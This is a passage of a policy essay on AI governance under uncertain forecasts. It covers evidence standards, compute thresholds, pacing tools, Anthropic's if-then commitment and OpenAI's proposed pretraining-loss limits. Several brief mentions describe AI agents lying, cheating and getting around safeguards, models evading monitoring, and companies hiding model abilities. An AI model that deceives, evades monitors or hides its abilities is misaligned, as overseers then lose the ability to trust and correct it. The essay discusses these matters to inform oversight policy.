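Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk but partly agrees with them about policy. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are real evidence. Strict rules make science slow, but they let people with very different starting opinions agree on what has been established. She expects governments that relaxed those rules would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI regulation. But she also thinks the same rules could be fatal when applied to AI, because AI changes much faster than scientists can study it.

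Cotra proposes speeding up the science. Ten or fifteen years ago, people could only speculate about whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet. Researchers now have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing on enough in time to justify serious technical standards, though she doesn't say how likely that is.

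Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more critical of demands for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own models. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, keep records and report incidents. They think these rules should need less proof than rules that limit what developers may build.

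The comparison with tobacco is a little unfair, because everyone now knows that tobacco is deadly. Someone could draw the opposite lesson from technologies that people feared for no good reason. But the point about who controls the evidence doesn't depend on the comparison. Anthropic's redactions in METR's study are a recent example of a developer controlling evidence.

### Preparing for the wrong system

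In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Anyone who prepares in 2026 for the AI of 2036 is at the early stage of this process, and may prepare for a system that nobody ever builds.

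The EU's AI Act is a mild example. When it was drafted, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and models trained with more compute were reliably more capable. Legislators therefore used a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify the models that need the strictest rules. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how the relationship between training compute and capability has been breaking down. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, synthetic data and *distillation*, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Rules based on compute often leave out the compute behind these methods.

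This mistake does little harm, because the largest developers still exceed the threshold and the European Commission can change it without passing a new law. Collingridge didn't think better prediction would solve his dilemma. He advised people to choose options they can correct quickly and cheaply once they learn more. For AI, that advice supports a threshold that an agency can revise rather than one written permanently into law, and spending in stages rather than all at once.

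Another reason to doubt early work is that AI may soon do it better. If the models of 2031 can do in a week what would take a team of researchers five years, it might be sensible to wait and use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people can't always leave these problems to future AI, because some arise before AI can help and some opportunities close early. Securing a model's weights, for example, does no good after someone has copied them.

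This reply is most convincing for measures that need laws, buildings, institutions or agreements between countries, since better AI would speed these up only partly. It is less convincing for research that consists mostly of thinking and writing code. But people still need to do some of that research before 2031, at least enough to check whether they can trust AI to do the rest.

### Which preparations need the best forecasts

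Some preparations make sense on almost any view of the next ten years, while others are a good idea only if a forecast is right about both when the systems will arrive and how dangerous they will be.

| Preparation | What the forecast has to get right | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Very little | The money is mostly wasted, and the results may attract investment in AI |
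| General resilience | That some serious harm is possible | Most of the benefit remains |
| Research with long lead times | Which problems will matter, and roughly when | Researchers may solve the wrong problem |
| If-then commitments | Which capability matters and how to detect it | The promised measure comes too late or for no good reason |
| Binding limits now | That danger is near and that the limit applies to its cause | People lose benefits, and the danger may grow elsewhere |

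Gathering evidence needs the least forecasting, but it can do harm. *Measuring is not enough anymore* argues that METR's chart of time horizons encourages investment in AI. It surveys the most widely read writing about the chart and finds no more emphasis on safety than in other writing about frontier AI, although it admits that the survey is neither complete nor unbiased. One piece, by a famous venture capital firm, treats the chart as the most solid basis for investing more. Evaluators could instead report privately to governments, but that would do little to create the public agreement that Cotra hopes for.

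General resilience includes faster repair of software flaws, better disease surveillance, and backup systems for hospitals and power grids. These would also help against human hackers and natural epidemics, so they would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience too, so it is one of the few policies both sides can support without first agreeing on a probability. But it may not help much against the most extreme dangers, such as an AI system that nobody can control.

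Much of the research with long lead times concerns ways to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. In a July 2026 open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The software developer Simon Willison reports that the letter had 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki and Amodei. Someone who isn't sure a slowdown will ever be necessary can still support this request, because it is only for the tools.

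Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show why such tools take time. They want to limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In their example, it falls from 66% to 20%, and about half of the company's compute then serves customers. To prove compliance, the company would have to log what all its chips were doing, and someone would have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen think that companies could cheat the basic version too easily, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Companies and auditors could hardly set all this up in the weeks after an alarm.

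Binding limits need the strongest support from forecasts, because their downsides start immediately. Lifland and colleagues propose that the US limit AI development at home before any international agreement. They expect this to slow China somewhat too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and fewer good methods to steal. They spent less than a week on their proposals and call them tentative, so the proposals are a reasonable way to start a discussion but not yet a sufficient basis for a law.

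### Anthropic's if-then commitment

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure once someone observes or expects a stated capability. A company that makes one has to work out how it would respond to a capability but doesn't have to predict when the capability will arrive. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of such commitments, in September 2023. Three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. Frequent revision lets the company correct mistakes, as Collingridge would advise, but the company could also use it to weaken a commitment just before it applies.

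One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. The simpler is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make two years of progress in one year, compared with the pace without much help from AI. This counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and progress seems likely to become even faster if the trend continues.

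The company can meet the second condition by observing or expecting the doubling. Its declaration of 10 November 2026 relied on expected progress. The day before, it had written in a published document that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the document assessed only that model, while the declaration was about where the company's research is heading.

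Acting on expectations gives a company more warning time. By the time a faster trend shows up in benchmark scores, the research that caused it is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will always act late. Even though it acted on expectations, Anthropic may have been almost four months late if its mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. METR thought this was plausible, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

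The disadvantage is that expectations are harder for outsiders to check than observations. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but couldn't publish them. The secrecy is less worrying here because a company has little reason to declare a threshold met too early. It would be a serious problem if a company used secret forecasts to argue that it hadn't met one.

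The "if" part of the commitment worked better than the "then" part, since Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Its policy includes plans to record critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and publish risk reports for outside review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. The company's own plans, as Zinner describes them, don't include a pause, though Amodei announced the six-week training delay later in the month.

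The policy's plan for this threshold includes internal tests that find more flaws than the bug bounty, and that measure was already in place when Anthropic declared the threshold met. Anthropic took 229 days to reach that goal, starting in February 2026 and finishing five weeks before the declaration. If it had started on the day of the declaration and the work had taken equally long, it would have finished in late June 2027. This is a small example of the benefit of preparing early, and it didn't require anyone to predict the date of the threshold.

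### A limit based on pretraining loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record in November 2026, he also proposed a new kind of commitment, in which developers would agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not train models beyond a limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. His example of the required progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes down.

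*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that he doesn't know which abilities will arrive at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, and that "we may not be testing for them today." Most if-then commitments fail in that situation, because nobody can write a test for an ability nobody has thought of. A limit on loss would still apply, because it depends on a model's general ability and not on any particular skill.

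In the earlier example, a government has two years' warning but needs six years to prepare a measure, so it goes four years without protection. If all developers stopped at such a limit until the measure was ready, the result would be a four-year delay instead. At OpenAI's recent pace, its models would reach 0.70 early in 2027, so the limit might apply almost immediately. A successor to chain-of-thought monitors is still a research problem, and nobody knows its lead time.

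Don't Worry About the Vase quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in support of the proposal. He thinks it would be very wise for developers to agree on common limits. Kaplan, who replied for Anthropic on 4 December, considers loss an excellent research tool and wants to work on shared measures, but he sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

The most obvious problem with a limit on loss is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, Kaplan points out that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Developers could also change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model worse, with almost no drawback.

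Kaplan is also concerned that the limit could make AI more dangerous. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. During reinforcement learning, models practise on simulated tasks called *environments*. Anthropic has thousands of these, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss alone belongs in the lower rows of the table of harmful measures, where p has to be much higher than 5%. Lorica notes another point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models.

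Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could be combined with Amodei's proposal to wait before using a new model for research. Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements" besides loss, so Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than the list of problems suggests. But adding measures brings back some of the difficulty that loss avoids, because someone has to design tests for abilities that models may not have yet.

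Developers would also need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with an average loss of 2 per word. If one uses 1.25 tokens per word and the other uses 2, their losses per token are 1.6 and 1.0, so the second seems far ahead. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, if both companies used the same test text. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could create a shared test fairly easily.

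They are more worried about an *overhang*, which is progress that builds up behind a limit while nobody is allowed to use it. Suppose a limit holds for a year while research continues at its usual speed, and developers then need three months to catch up with the old trend. A model that would have arrived after 6 months arrives after about 13, which gives people 7 more months to prepare for it. But a model due after 15 months still arrives on time, and all 15 months of progress come within the last three. OpenAI's recent loss record may show what this looks like, if gw is right that the company applied two years of accumulated research at once.

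An overhang could also benefit whoever breaks the limit or steals the unused research. Larsen and colleagues therefore want limits on research into better pretraining methods as well as on training runs. They also think today's base models may already be good enough for a company to build a superhuman AI researcher by improving only the later stages of training. If so, a limit on loss would come too late to prevent it.

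They support the proposal even in its simplest form, in which developers train no models with a lower loss for the next few months. They think an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. They want independent auditors who can inspect training data and methods, and train a model further to reveal abilities that a company has hidden. A limit could bind companies only after they gave these auditors access, so work on auditing has to start before the limit does.
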